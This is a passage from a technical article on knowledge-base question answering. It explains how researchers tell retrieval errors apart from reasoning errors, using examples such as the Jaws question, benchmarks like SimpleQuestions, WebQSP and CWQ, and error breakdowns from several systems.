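# Fact Retrieval and Reasoning in Knowledge-Base Question Answering: How Failures Are Diagnosed

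## Knowledge bases, and the two steps from question to answer

Knowledge-base question answering is the task of answering questions posed in ordinary language using a knowledge base, which is a store of facts kept in a fixed structure. Two examples are Wikidata, which volunteers edit and the Wikimedia Foundation hosts, and Freebase, which the company Metaweb opened in 2007 and Google later took over. Many of the standard tests use Freebase. A system has to find the few relevant facts among many millions, then work out the answer from them. A wrong answer doesn't show which of these steps failed, and the two failures need different remedies. A better search doesn't help a system that already has the right facts but combines them wrongly. Researchers have devised several ways to tell the two failures apart, all of which depend on where one considers search to end and reasoning to begin in a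 given system.

### Facts as triples

A knowledge base holds its facts as triples, each made of a subject, a relation and an object. The web's standards body, the World Wide Web Consortium, uses the same unit. W3C's *RDF 1.2 Concepts and Abstract Data Model* defines a graph as a set of triples, which one can draw as nodes joined by arrows, and a knowledge base seen this way goes by the name of knowledge graph. Take the question "Where was the director of Jaws born?" Two triples are enough to answer it:

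- (Jaws, directed by, Steven Spielberg)
- (Steven Spielberg, place of birth, Cincinnati)

Jaws, Steven Spielberg and Cincinnati are entities, and "directed by" and "place of birth" are relations. A hop is one step along a relation, so this question needs two hops. Jaws is the topic entity, the entity that the question names and the search starts from. This question is harder than "Where was Steven Spielberg born?" because it doesn't name Spielberg, so the system has to identify him before it can look up his birthplace.

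Entities have identifiers as well as names, so the film Jaws and the novel Jaws have separate entries under one name. *Complex Knowledge Base Question Answering*, a survey by Lan, He and colleagues (2022), gives the example of the television presenter Jeff Probst, whose Freebase identifier is m:02pbp9. The survey also describes how Freebase stores facts that do not fit into three slots. "Jeff Probst was married to Shelley Wright in 1996" joins two people and a year, so Freebase adds an artificial node for the marriage and attaches all three to it. Such nodes make hop counts a little misleading. A Freebase query for the actor who voices the cartoon character Meg Griffin goes from Meg to a node for the television appearance, and from there to the actor, which makes two hops for what most people would call one fact.

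The usual language for questioning such a store is SPARQL. W3C's *SPARQL 1.2 Query Language* (2026) is still a working draft, and the version in force dates from 2013. With plain names in place of identifiers, the Jaws question looks like this:

```
SELECT ?city WHERE {
  Jaws     directed_by     ?person .
  ?person  place_of_birth  ?city .
}
```

Words that begin with a question mark are variables. The database finds every way to fill them in so that both lines match stored triples, and returns the values of ?city. A formal query of this kind is called a logical form.

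### Four steps, and a failure at each

Answering begins with entity linking, which matches the name in the question to an entry in the knowledge base. Suppose the linker picks Peter Benchley's novel instead of the film. A novel has no director, so the search returns nothing, or a system built to always give an answer follows the "author" relation and answers New York, where Benchley was born. Every step after linking may have worked correctly. Lan and colleagues note that most systems use an off-the-shelf linking tool, whose errors carry through to the answer. Many experiments skip this step. *EPERM* (Long, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025), for instance, assumes that the topic entities are already linked, following earlier work. Scores from such experiments don't include linking errors, so the same systems would probably do worse on raw questions.

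The next step is relation selection, in which the system must match the word "director" to the right relation among the about 20 thousand in the version of Freebase that Long and colleagues use. If it chooses "produced by", it reaches Richard Zanuck and David Brown and returns their birthplaces, Los Angeles and New York. Checking the form of the answer would not catch this error, because each output is a city, and the birthplace of somebody who made the film. *The Value of Semantic Parse Labeling for Knowledge Base Question Answering* (Yih, Richardson and colleagues, 2016) reports a similar error in practice. For the question "what are the songs that justin bieber write?", a system chose the relation from an artist to recorded tracks instead of the one from a composer to compositions.

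The system then collects the triples it will answer from, called its subgraph. It cannot include everything near the topic entity, because the number of triples grows exponentially with the number of hops. *LSP-RAG* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to keep the subgraph small. The retriever lists every triple that touches the topic entity, in either direction. A small language model scores each triple against the question and the results of earlier hops, and the retriever keeps the highest-scoring ones, 20 in the paper's experiments. The entities at the far ends of those triples become the starting points of the next hop. For the Jaws question, the retriever has to keep the "directed by" triple in the first hop, when it also lists triples for the cast, the composer and the release date. In the second hop, it lists everything about Spielberg and has to keep his birthplace from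 among many films and awards. If it drops the birthplace, the subgraph holds only half of what the question needs. Liu and colleagues include earlier hops in the scoring because a triple that looks irrelevant on its own may link an earlier step to the answer.

Last, the system derives the answer. Even with both triples, it may output "Steven Spielberg" because it stopped at the person instead of continuing to the city. This step is more demanding for harder questions. Lan and colleagues compare two questions about the nominees of a television programme, The Jeff Probst Show. One asks for the first wife of the TV producer among them, the other for the wife of the first TV producer among them. Both draw on much the same part of the graph, but "first" sorts marriages in one question and producers in the other. A system that attaches the word wrongly will fail however good its search was.

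### Where retrieval ends in three kinds of system

The survey by Lan and colleagues sorted systems into those that write a query and those that fetch a subgraph. *Towards Open-World Retrieval-Augmented Generation on Knowledge Graph* (2025) divides the subgraph methods into single-pass and iterative retrieval. Today's agents belong to the iterative group. The boundary between finding facts and reasoning from them differs among these types.

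A semantic parser turns the question into a logical form, which the database then executes. Lan and colleagues divide the procedure into four modules, which encode the question, produce a query skeleton with the entities and relations left blank, fill in the blanks from the knowledge base, and run the completed query. For the Jaws question, the skeleton is a chain of two unnamed relations starting from an unnamed entity.

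The database engine runs the query without error, finding and joining the triples in a single operation. All the mistakes happen earlier, while the parser is writing the query, when the system may not have fetched any facts. Suppose the parser writes "produced_by" instead of "directed_by". We could call this a retrieval failure, because the query returns the wrong triples, or equally a failure to interpret the question, which most people would consider a reasoning failure. I see nothing in the output that would settle which it is, and there is no separate set of retrieved evidence to inspect.

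The parser does output a query, which one can compare with the correct query piece by piece. This comparison is useful even when the answer is right, because a wrong query can return a correct answer, which Lan and colleagues call spurious reasoning. For a film whose director was also its only producer, the "produced_by" query returns the right city even though it looks up the producer instead of the director.

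Retrieve-then-reason systems have a much plainer boundary. The retriever hands over a subgraph and a second component, nowadays usually a language model, reads it as text. Liu and colleagues write this as

$$a_q = \mathrm{LLM}([q; \mathcal{T}_q^*]),$$

where $q$ is the question, $\mathcal{T}_q^*$ the set of selected triples and $a_q$ the answer. Anyone can open $\mathcal{T}_q^*$ and check whether the two Jaws triples are in it. If they are and the answer is wrong, the fault lies with the reader. If they are not, the reader had no chance, unless the language model happened to remember the missing fact from its training.

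When a system has more than two stages, a diagnosis has to specify where retrieval ends and reasoning begins. The system of Long and colleagues has three stages: the first retrieves a subgraph, the second selects and weights the paths in it that seem to support an answer, and the third answers from those paths. If the subgraph contains Spielberg's birthplace but the second stage discards it, someone who inspects the subgraph will record a reasoning error, while someone who inspects what reached the third stage will record a retrieval error.

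Agents query the knowledge base step by step, with a language model choosing each query based on the results so far. The agent in *Peak-Then-Collapse and the Four Interface Channels of Knowledge-Graph Tool Use* (2026) has up to five turns per question and four commands, which list the relations into or out of an entity, or the entities at the other end of a given relation. The Jaws question takes four turns: listing the relations of Jaws, following "directed by" to Spielberg, listing the relations of Spielberg, and following "place of birth" to Cincinnati. Sun, Hao and colleagues (2026) give their agent in *Search-on-Graph-R1* a single search command, a design they say "fuses retrieval and reasoning into a single loop".

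The fusion makes the agent more flexible but its failures harder to diagnose. If the agent follows "produced by" at the second turn, it never retrieves Spielberg's birthplace. The missing fact makes this look like a retrieval failure, but every command worked correctly and the cause was the language model's choice of relation. Sun and colleagues encountered a problem of this kind. An earlier version of their search command took one entity at a time, and when a question required the agent to expand several entities, the model often expanded only some and missed the answers behind the rest. They changed the command to accept a list of entities.

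The responses to individual commands only partly show what went wrong. *Peak-Then-Collapse and the Four Interface Channels of Knowledge-Graph Tool Use* classes each response as successful, empty or off-schema, but a request for the producers of Jaws counts as successful even if the question didn't ask for them. An empty response is also ambiguous. The agent in *AutoSchema* (2026) writes and runs SPARQL queries, and treats an empty result as a hint that the entity, relation, path or data source may be wrong. That is a sensible reason to try again, but the result could be empty either because the search mistakenly started from the novel or because nobody ever entered the fact.

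### Names for the failures

A knowledge gap is a needed fact that the knowledge base does not contain. A retrieval error is a failure to retrieve a needed fact that the knowledge base does contain. A reasoning error is a wrong answer from a system that has retrieved all the needed facts. For the Jaws question, linking to the novel, following the producer relation and missing the birthplace are all retrieval errors, because each leaves out at least one of the two needed triples. The only reasoning error is answering "Steven Spielberg" after retrieving both triples.

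These definitions cover where the facts were but explain little about why. They can also undercount reasoning errors. When a triple is missing, the failure is counted as a retrieval error, even though the reasoner might also have failed with the full evidence. A low count of reasoning errors can therefore mean either that the reasoner is good or that it seldom received all the evidence it needed.

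Researchers apply these definitions to a whole test set by measuring coverage. Answer coverage is the share of questions whose correct answer is in the retrieved evidence. Path coverage is the share for which the system retrieved the whole answer path, meaning every triple that leads from the topic entity to the answer. A subgraph with (Steven Spielberg, place of birth, Cincinnati) but without the "directed by" triple contains the answer but not the whole path. If the system then answers wrongly, the error counts as a reasoning error under answer coverage and a retrieval error under path coverage. Because a complete path always includes the answer, answer coverage is always at least as high as path coverage, and using it tends to attribute more errors to reasoning.

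Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Clearing the FoG*, draw the same distinction for single questions. In their terms an answer is correct if it matches the benchmark's, reached if it appears among the entities that the knowledge graph returned, and supported if the correct query, run on the retrieved triples alone, would yield it. They also measure partial success with

$$\mathrm{Cov} = \frac{|\mathcal{T} \cap \mathcal{S}^*|}{|\mathcal{S}^*|},$$

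where $\mathcal{T}$ is everything the agent retrieved and $\mathcal{S}^*$ the set of supporting triples listed for the question. A system that finds one of the two Jaws triples scores one half. Path coverage counts the questions that score 1. An agent can answer correctly and still score below 1, so a right answer is no proof that both steps worked.

Answer coverage is much easier to measure, because every benchmark lists its answers but few list the paths. Most record at best a logical form, so recovering the supporting triples means enumerating and checking paths for each question. There may also be more than one good path. If the knowledge base also stores the reverse triple (Steven Spielberg, director of, Jaws), a system that retrieves it has what it needs, but a strict comparison with the listed triples will penalize the system.

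### Exact match, Hits@1 and F1

Many questions have several correct answers, and the common scores treat them differently. Exact match gives credit only if the set of predicted answers equals the gold set, the one that the benchmark marks as correct. Hits@1 asks only whether the top-ranked prediction is in the gold set. F1 gives partial credit. It combines precision $P$, the share of predictions that are correct, with recall $R$, the share of gold answers that the system found:

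$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Take "Who produced Jaws?", with Zanuck and Brown as the gold answers.

| Predictions, in order | Exact match | Hits@1 | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zanuck | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Zanuck, Brown, Spielberg | 0 | 1 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Spielberg, Zanuck, Brown | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Brown, Zanuck | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

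The result depends a fair amount on which score is used. The best system that Yih and colleagues trained had an average F1 of 71.7% but gave exactly the right answer set for 63.9% of the questions.

Papers use metric names inconsistently. *Search-on-Graph-R1* reports "exact match accuracy (Hits@1)", as though the two were one score. Liu and colleagues count a prediction as correct if it matches any gold answer and call the result accuracy. In *Peak-Then-Collapse and the Four Interface Channels of Knowledge-Graph Tool Use*, exact match compares strings after converting them to lowercase and removing articles, punctuation and extra spaces. The choice of metric also varies with system design. According to Lan and colleagues, semantic parsers usually report F1 and retrieval-based systems usually report Hits@1. Comparing an F1 score with a Hits@1 score does not show which design is better.

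### WebQSP, CWQ and the afterlife of Freebase

Two benchmarks come up often. Yih and colleagues published WebQuestionsSP (WebQSP), which has 4,737 questions over Freebase, each with a SPARQL query and needing at most two hops. ComplexWebQuestions (CWQ) has 34,689 questions, also over Freebase, that need up to four hops. Talmor and Berant (2018), in *The Web as a Knowledge-base for Answering Complex Questions*, built CWQ by making WebQSP's queries more complicated and paying crowd workers to rephrase the results as natural questions.

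About 45% of the CWQ questions are compositions, which replace a named entity with a description of it, as in the Jaws question, where "the director of Jaws" replaces "Steven Spielberg". Another 45% add another condition on the answer, and the rest ask for a maximum or minimum or compare a value with a threshold. Talmor and Berant acknowledge that automatic generation makes the mix of questions artificial. Questions in both sets are more demanding than those in SimpleQuestions, a benchmark of one-fact questions, but neither set's answer key should be treated as perfect.

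Google shut Freebase down in May 2016. Its last version, which Yih and colleagues used for their labels, dates from 9 August 2015. Researchers still run copies of the data on their own servers, and the agent in *Search-on-Graph-R1* queries one of them. Liu and colleagues also use WebQSP as one of their four test sets. Freebase remains attractive because the benchmarks' queries and answers are based on its data and do not go out of date with respect to it.

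WebQSP also has few outright knowledge gaps, because its annotators set aside 1,073 of the 5,810 original questions when they could not write a complete query for them. Some of those questions were unclear, and others were unsuited to Freebase. The full Freebase can answer most of the remaining questions, but few systems search all of it. Long and colleagues describe their copy as having about 126 million triples, while the agent in *Peak-Then-Collapse and the Four Interface Channels of Knowledge-Graph Tool Use* works on CWQ with the 8.3 million that remain after filtering. If the filter has removed Spielberg's birthplace, the agent faces a knowledge gap, whereas a system that fails to find the same triple in the larger copy has made a retrieval error.

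## Questions that need only one fact

Researchers can study search on its own by asking questions that need almost no reasoning once the fact is found. "Where was Steven Spielberg born?" needs a single triple, and the answer is that triple's object. The system doesn't have to chain hops or compare dates, so a wrong answer almost always means that it picked the wrong triple. The test is imperfect, mostly because many short questions have several reasonable readings and the benchmark accepts only one.

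### Building SimpleQuestions

Bordes, Usunier and colleagues (2015) introduced SimpleQuestions, the usual benchmark for such questions, in *Large-scale Simple Question Answering with Memory Networks*. They started with facts from FB2M, an extract of Freebase with about 2 million entities and 14 million triples. They removed facts whose subject and relation had more than ten objects, because these lead to useless questions like "Name a person who is an actor?" They then sampled the rest, favouring facts with rarer relations. For each sampled fact, a human annotator wrote a question that mentioned the subject and the relation and had the object as its answer. Annotators could skip facts they knew nothing about and were told to vary their wording when similar facts came up.

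This produced 108,442 questions, each with the triple that answers it. The triple matters for diagnosis because anyone can check whether a system found that exact fact. Bordes and colleagues count a prediction as correct if its subject and relation match the label. For "What do Jamaican people speak?" the system has to produce (Jamaica, language spoken, ?), and the knowledge base fills in the answer. They call the task simple because it needs little reasoning, though the system still has to find one fact among millions.

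### How the memory network picks a triple

Their system is a memory network, a neural network that reads from a large store of items, in this case Freebase facts. Given "Where was Steven Spielberg born?", it first finds every run of consecutive words (an n-gram) that matches the name of a Freebase entity. It generally drops a run contained in a longer match, such as "Steven" in "Steven Spielberg". For each of the five longest matches, it keeps the two entities with the most links in Freebase, for a maximum of ten entities. Every fact with one of these entities as its subject becomes a candidate.

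The network then scores each candidate fact $y$ against the question $q$:

$$S(q,y) = \cos\big(\mathbf{W}_V\, g(q),\; \mathbf{W}_S\, f(y)\big).$$

Here $g(q)$ records which words and entity names occur in the question, and $f(y)$ records the subject, relation and objects of the fact. The matrices $\mathbf{W}_V$ and $\mathbf{W}_S$ map these records to embeddings, which are vectors of the same dimension. The cosine is close to 1 when the vectors point in nearly the same direction.

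Training adjusts the matrices so that the right fact $y$ scores higher than a wrong fact $y'$ by at least a margin $\gamma$, which Bordes and colleagues set to 0.1. The loss for one comparison is

$$\ell = \max\big(0,\; \gamma - S(q,y) + S(q,y')\big).$$

If the correct birthplace fact scores 0.80 and an incorrect film credit scores 0.75, the loss is 0.05, and training widens the gap between them. If the film credit scores 0.60, the loss is zero and nothing changes. The wrong facts are made by replacing part of the right fact with part of a random one. Bordes and colleagues also tried wrong facts that were harder to rule out, drawn from the same question's candidates, but accuracy rose only from 62.1% to 62.2%.

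Finally, the network returns the object or objects of the highest-scoring fact. This step involves no further selection, so it can't introduce an error if the search found the right fact.

### Dividing up the errors

The best versions of the network reached 62–63% accuracy, and the right fact was among the candidates for about 86% of the questions. The network therefore picked the right fact for roughly 72–73% of the questions where it was a candidate. Of the 37–38 percentage points of error, about 14 come from candidate generation, where the right fact never reached the scoring step. The other 23 or 24, a little over three fifths of the total, come from ranking, where another candidate scored higher.

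Perfect ranking would have raised accuracy to 86%, while perfect candidate generation would have raised it to only about 72–73%, assuming ranking still succeeded at the same rate. Even that estimate is probably too high, because the missing facts tend to belong to entities with few links or unusual names, and a longer list of candidates gives the ranker more chances to make a mistake.

I would count the 23 or 24 points as retrieval errors, because the network's whole job is to find one fact and the ranker only matches "born" with "place of birth". Someone who treats the candidate list as the retrieved evidence would count them as reasoning errors, and could therefore report many reasoning errors on a task that involves hardly any reasoning.

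A second experiment supports the view that ranking was hard in itself. In *Hierarchical Memory Networks*, Chandar, Ahn and colleagues (2016) removed the name-matching filter and gave their network a memory of only the 108,442 facts behind the SimpleQuestions questions. The right fact was always in the memory, but the network answered only 59.5% of the test questions correctly when it attended to every fact, and 62.2% when it concentrated on the ten best matches. Their model was simpler than that of Bordes and colleagues and had far more facts to compare per question, so the similar scores are partly a coincidence. They also tried three faster search methods that look at only part of the memory. Accuracy fell to 51.5% with the best method and 32.4% with the worst, though later adjustments raised the best to about 53%.

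### One fact or two

Whether a question counts as a one-fact question depends on how the knowledge base stores its facts. Freebase stores facts such as marriages using artificial nodes, known as mediator nodes, which add an extra hop. Bordes and colleagues removed these nodes and linked the entities directly, labelling each new link with the second of the two relations it replaced. On WebQuestions, the collection from which WebQSP derives, this raised the share of questions that a single fact could answer from around 65% to 86%, without changing the questions or answers. So about three fifths of the questions that had seemed to need several facts needed only one.

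Other counts show that the share of one-fact questions depends on how they are defined. Long and colleagues class 65.49% of WebQSP as one-hop questions, which agrees with the figure from before the nodes were removed. Han, Topić and colleagues (2020), in *An empirical analysis of existing systems and datasets*, keep only 2,603 of WebQSP's questions, or 55%, because they also exclude questions with an extra condition, such as "What character did Natalie Portman play in Star Wars?"

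That question also shows the drawback of flattening, which makes the common questions easier but some others impossible. The mediator node connects the actor, the character and the film. Removing it leaves direct links from Portman to every character she has played, and those links don't show which film each character is from.

The choice of relations has a similar effect. *RFKG-CoT* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Who is Justin Bieber's brother?" A system can answer this in one hop if the knowledge base has a "brother" relation. Otherwise, it has to go to Bieber's father and then to the father's other sons, which most people would describe as reasoning. A claim that a system is bad at two-hop reasoning is therefore partly a claim about the knowledge base, and comparisons between systems only make sense if they use the same version of it.

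### Who wrote Gulliver's Travels?

By 2018 the best scores on SimpleQuestions had reached about 77%. Petrochuk and Zettlemoyer (2018), in *SimpleQuestions Nearly Solved*, showed that many of the remaining errors came from ambiguous questions rather than failures of search. For example, one question is "who wrote gulliver's travels?", and FB2M has four entities with that name: the book, a television miniseries, an American film and a French film. "Wrote" could refer to the author of a book, the writer of a film or the person credited with its story. The question is labeled with the miniseries and the "story by" relation, so a system that picks the book and its author, as most people would, gets no credit.

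To find out how common this is, Petrochuk and Zettlemoyer looked up every entity with the same name as the labelled subject. They replaced the name in the question with a placeholder, as in "who wrote e?", and collected every relation paired with that pattern in the dataset. A question has several valid readings if more than one combination of these entities and relations exists in the knowledge base, which was true of 3,675 of the 10,845 questions they examined (33.9%).

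A system that always guesses the most common reading in the data will be right on somewhat more than half of the ambiguous questions, which puts the highest achievable accuracy at 85.2%. Another 1.8% of the questions never mention their subject. For example, the subject of "Which book is written about?" is California, which no system could know from the question. Subtracting these questions lowers the maximum to 83.4%.

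Petrochuk and Zettlemoyer's own system used standard parts. One neural model marked the words that name the subject, and a second classified the relation. If several entities still fitted, the system took the one with the most facts of that relation. It scored 78.1%, a record at the time. When they counted any valid reading as correct, the score rose to 91.5%, so 13.4 of the 21.9 points of error came from choosing a valid reading that was not the labelled one.

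They put 1.9 of the remaining 8.5 points down to noise such as the missing subjects, and read 50 of the errors behind the rest. In 14 of the 50, the question supported the system's answer just as well as the label. Their automatic check had missed these because it relied on exact wording, so that "what classification is e" and "what classification is the e" counted as different patterns. The other 36 were mistakes by the system:

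- In 16 cases the relation had appeared fewer than ten times in training.
- In 14 cases the system had marked the wrong words as the subject.
- In 2 cases the question was ungrammatical. The paper doesn't break down the last four.

If the sample is typical, the system's clear mistakes account for between four and five percentage points of error, about a fifth of its total. The sample is small, so this figure could easily be off by a point or so, but that would not change the broad picture. The ceiling is also an estimate. Petrochuk and Zettlemoyer mention an earlier report of 86.8%, which is above their ceiling, but neither they nor another group could reproduce it.

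This also changes how to interpret the 2015 results. The memory network kept only two entities per name, so at least two of the four versions of Gulliver's Travels never became candidates. If the labelled version was one of those, the failure counted as a candidate-generation error, and if it was a candidate but ranked below the book, as a ranking error. The published totals don't show how many of the 37 or 38 points come from such cases.

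### Moving to questions from other people

Han and colleagues tested whether a score close to the ceiling means that looking up one fact is a solved problem. They ran four systems built for SimpleQuestions on other datasets, filtered so that every question needed just one triple from FB2M. The table gives the accuracy of two of the systems. BuboQA uses separate classifiers for the entity and the relation, while KEQA maps the question to points in a learned embedding of the knowledge graph.

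| Training questions | Test questions | BuboQA | KEQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQuestions | SimpleQuestions | 74.8% | 75.4% |
| WebQSP | WebQSP | 61.2% | 65.2% |
| SimpleQuestions | WebQSP | 41.8% | 40.4% |
| WebQSP | SimpleQuestions | 16.5% | 38.0% |

Even without any transfer, systems score 10 to 14 points lower on WebQSP than on SimpleQuestions. The same method gives WebQSP a slightly higher ceiling of 86.85%, so ambiguity doesn't explain the gap. SimpleQuestions has about 60 times as much training data, but when Han and colleagues cut it down to the size of WebQSP, BuboQA lost only about two points, so the amount of training data doesn't explain the gap either. They did find that entity linking was worse on WebQSP, where BuboQA had the right entity among its top 50 for only 78.2% of questions, compared with 90.4% on SimpleQuestions. People who type questions into a search engine use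 short names like "Mexico", which matches more than a thousand Freebase entities, many of them songs and albums.

Transfer between datasets causes a different problem, mostly in identifying relations. When BuboQA trained on SimpleQuestions instead of WebQSP, its entity linking on WebQSP got worse by 2.3 points, while the share of questions with the right relation among its top five fell by 12.8 points. Names look much the same across datasets, but the wording of a relation depends on how the question was produced. SimpleQuestions annotators saw the fact as they wrote and tended to echo it, so a question about the relation "music.artist.genre" would begin "What type of music". WebQSP has "What music did Beethoven compose?" for the same relation.

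BuboQA's accuracy collapsed in the table's last row because it can only choose relations that it saw in training, and 63% of the SimpleQuestions validation questions use a relation that is missing from the WebQSP training set. KEQA can score unseen relations and did much better, though it still lost about half of its accuracy.

Some of the errors on these questions also come from the labels. Han and colleagues read 309 errors that the four systems made on WebQSP after the switch to training on SimpleQuestions. In about a third of them, the prediction was acceptable but differed from the label. For "Who is Aidan Davis?" the labeled relation is the person's profession, while systems trained on SimpleQuestions tended to choose "notable types", which often holds the same value. So these systems partly learn which of two equivalent relations a dataset's annotators preferred, which raises their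 scores on that dataset without making them better at finding facts.

### Language models on single facts

Most of these systems are small by today's standards, and none is a large language model. There is less recent evidence on language models than one might expect for so basic a task. Zhang and colleagues report that ChatGPT, answering from memory, got 20.0% of SimpleQuestions right. When a separate graph model supplied ten candidate answers and a path to each, ChatGPT got 79.2% and GPT-4 got 87.0%. ChatGPT's 59-point gain suggests that most of its failures were due to not having the fact. However, the graph model had trained on SimpleQuestions and searched only the immediate neighbourhood of the topic entity, which is much easier than starting from the whole of Freebase.

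Zhang and colleagues' 87.0% is consistent with the 83.4% ceiling because they score answers, whereas the ceiling is for matching the labelled subject and relation. A system can fail to match those labels and still give the expected answer. For example, the book's author and the person credited with the miniseries' story are presumably both Jonathan Swift.

An agent that has to find everything for itself does worse. In *GRASP*, Walter and Bast (2025) gave GPT-4.1 tools for searching a knowledge graph and running SPARQL queries, with no training on the benchmark. Its average F1 was 59.8% on the Freebase version of SimpleQuestions, 67.6% on the Wikidata version and 53.5% on the version for DBpedia, a graph extracted from Wikipedia. Each figure is based on 50 questions and could be off by more than ten points, so the ranking of the three is unreliable. Across all their benchmarks, they noticed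 that the agent often made up a relation instead of searching for one, even after queries had failed. They also found ambiguous questions for which both the agent's query and the benchmark's were reasonable.

GPT-4.1 is not necessarily worse at lookup than the systems of 2018, which were trained on 75,910 questions that reflected the annotators' habits. Walter and Bast have some evidence that such habits matter. On WebQSP, giving the smaller GPT-4.1 mini three similar solved questions raised its F1 from 46.1% to 71.0%.

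Reading off a fact is comparatively easy for a language model once the fact is in its prompt. *KG-LLM-Bench* (Markowitz, Galiya and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on five kinds of task, giving them a graph of 200 triples as text. The easiest task was checking whether a particular triple was in the graph. On counting questions, the models were right over 80% of the time when there was one triple to count, but only around 10% of the time for the largest counts. These models date from 2024, and current ones probably do better. Still, they sometimes made mistakes even when the answer depended on a single triple in the prompt, so an error on a one-fact question isn't necessarily a search error.

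Language models that answer from memory can also fail to retrieve facts they have stored. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 single facts from Wikipedia. They call a fact encoded if the model can supply it when given the passage that originally preceded it, and known if the model also correctly answers four separate questions about it, two of which ask in the reverse direction. GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, among the strongest models tested, had encoded 95–98% of the facts, but models of this class failed to recall 26–34% of them when they had to answer straight away. As with the memory network's ranking errors, the fact was available but the system didn't select it. Part of the gap follows from the definitions, because a fact counts as encoded after one correct answer but counts as known only if every answer is correct.

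When Calderon and colleagues let the models generate intermediate reasoning before answering, the failures fell to 11–12%, a surprising result for questions that require no reasoning. They argue that the extra text helps a model retrieve stored facts, because the gains were far larger for encoded facts than for the others. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) reports the same effect and traces it to two mechanisms. The additional tokens give the model room for more computation, whatever their content, and mentioning related facts makes the right one easier to produce. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) gets a comparable improvement from reinforcement learning, which turns correct answers that a model rarely produced into its usual ones. So if a system scores higher with reasoning switched on, the questions may not have needed reasoning, and the system may only have become better at finding the fact.

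## Sorting wrong answers by whether the evidence was retrieved

For questions that need several facts, researchers most often separate retrieval errors from reasoning errors by running the unmodified system on a benchmark and checking, for each wrong answer, whether the system had retrieved the needed evidence.

Sorting wrong answers by whether the evidence was retrieved takes little more than the system's logs and an answer key, but the results vary widely. Missing evidence accounts for at least 84% of the errors in one system from 2026 and for as little as 16% in another. This difference is partly real and partly due to what the researchers counted as evidence.

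### The four outcomes

Let $R$ mean that the system retrieved the needed evidence for a question, and $\neg R$ that it didn't. The system's accuracy is then

$$P(\text{correct}) = P(R)\,P(\text{correct}\mid R) + P(\neg R)\,P(\text{correct}\mid \neg R).$$

Here $P(R)$ is the share of questions for which the evidence was retrieved, and $P(\text{correct}\mid R)$ is the accuracy on those questions. The second product covers questions that the system got right without the evidence, usually because the language model remembered the answer. The equation holds for any definition of $R$, so it can't be used to detect a bad one.

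Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *STEM*, published all four numbers needed to apply it. Their system first splits a question into short statements with placeholders. For "Where is the arena stadium of the team whose mascot is Clutch the Bear?" it writes that ENT1's mascot is Clutch the Bear and that ENT1's arena stadium is ENT2. A second model turns these statements into triples with Freebase relation names, and a search looks for a part of the graph with the same shape. A language model then answers from whatever the search found. On WebQSP the outcomes were:

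| | Right answer | Wrong answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence retrieved | 83.01% | 4.12% | 87.13% |
| Evidence not retrieved | 7.34% | 5.53% | 12.87% |
| Total | 90.35% | 9.65% | 100% |

Of the 9.65 points of error, 5.53 (57.3%) occurred on questions where the evidence was not retrieved, and Yu and colleagues conclude that retrieval is the main source of errors. Dividing the correct answers in each row by the row total gives the two accuracies in the equation, which are about 95% (83.01/87.13) with the evidence and about 57% (7.34/12.87) without it.

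One might expect perfect retrieval to remove all 5.53 points of error. But the reader still makes mistakes when it has the evidence, so some of those questions would stay wrong. If it answered the 12.87% as accurately as it answers the others, the gain would be

$$0.1287 \times (0.953 - 0.570) \approx 0.049,$$

or about 4.9 points. A perfect reader with the current retriever would gain 4.1 points, the whole of the other error cell. The two repairs are therefore worth nearly the same, which the 57.3% figure doesn't make obvious.

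The 4.9-point gain holds only if the questions with failed retrieval are no harder to reason about than the rest. This is probably too optimistic, since unusual wording or a long path is likely to make both retrieval and reasoning harder. If the reader answered only 80% of these questions correctly when given the evidence, perfect retrieval would add 3.0 points. The gain would reach the full 5.53 points only if the reader answered all of them correctly.

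The estimate also assumes that a better retriever would add the missing evidence and change nothing else, but retrieving more usually brings in more irrelevant triples. STEM normally follows only the best match when it expects one answer, and every match above a threshold when it expects several. When Yu and colleagues used the threshold for all questions, F1 on WebQSP rose from 76.2% to 78.5%, but Hits@1 fell from 90.9% to 89.4%, which they attributed to irrelevant evidence. Wu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *KG-TRACES*, found something similar with a model that proposes relation paths and follows them in the graph. It scored best on CWQ with three proposed paths and noticeably worse with four.

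The split also depends on which stage of the system one checks. Yu and colleagues made a second, similar table that checks the planned triples instead of the retrieved ones. Only 16.4% of the wrong answers had a faulty plan. So most errors arise after the planning stage, but more than half arise before the reader. The second table's four cells sum to 101.5%, so its figures are approximate at best.

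### Two opposite results

*Explore-over-Graph* (El Khatib and Difallah, 2026) presents the strongest case that retrieval is to blame for wrong answers. Its agent, XoG, is built for graphs with missing facts. It splits the question into sub-questions and explores the graph hop by hop. At each hop, a language model picks promising relations and then promising entities. The candidates include entities that aren't linked to the current one in the graph but that an embedding model predicts should be. The language model then decides whether the resulting chains are enough to answer the question.

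An error is a selection error if a retrieved chain contained the correct answer, and a retrieval gap if none did. With the graph complete, retrieval gaps made up 84.1% of the errors on WebQSP and 86.1% on CWQ. After 80% of the triples in the gold paths were deleted, these shares rose to 93.4% and 93.5%. Many of the added failures are knowledge gaps, so the figures for the complete graph better reflect the retriever's performance.

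Zarrinkia, Srinivasan and Thomo (2026), in *The Reasoning Bottleneck in Graph-RAG*, reached the opposite conclusion about KET-RAG. This system uses a graph that a language model extracts from documents, rather than a curated knowledge base. Its retriever returns about 10,000 tokens of context, made up of entity and relationship descriptions, summaries and passages of the original text. Zarrinkia and colleagues took 500 questions from each of three multi-hop benchmarks, HotpotQA, MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA (2Wiki). They counted the evidence as retrieved if the answer string appeared anywhere in the context.

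By this test, KET-RAG retrieved the evidence for 90.8% of the questions in HotpotQA, 77.2% in MuSiQue and 81.0% in 2Wiki. The reader, Llama-3.1-8B, answered only 67.0%, 23.6% and 31.4% correctly. The answer was in the context for 84%, 73% and 80% of its errors.

The published percentages of errors are hard to compare between systems with such different accuracies. The next table converts them to percentages of all questions, using each system's published accuracy.

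| System and benchmark | Wrong with evidence | Wrong without evidence | Share of errors without evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
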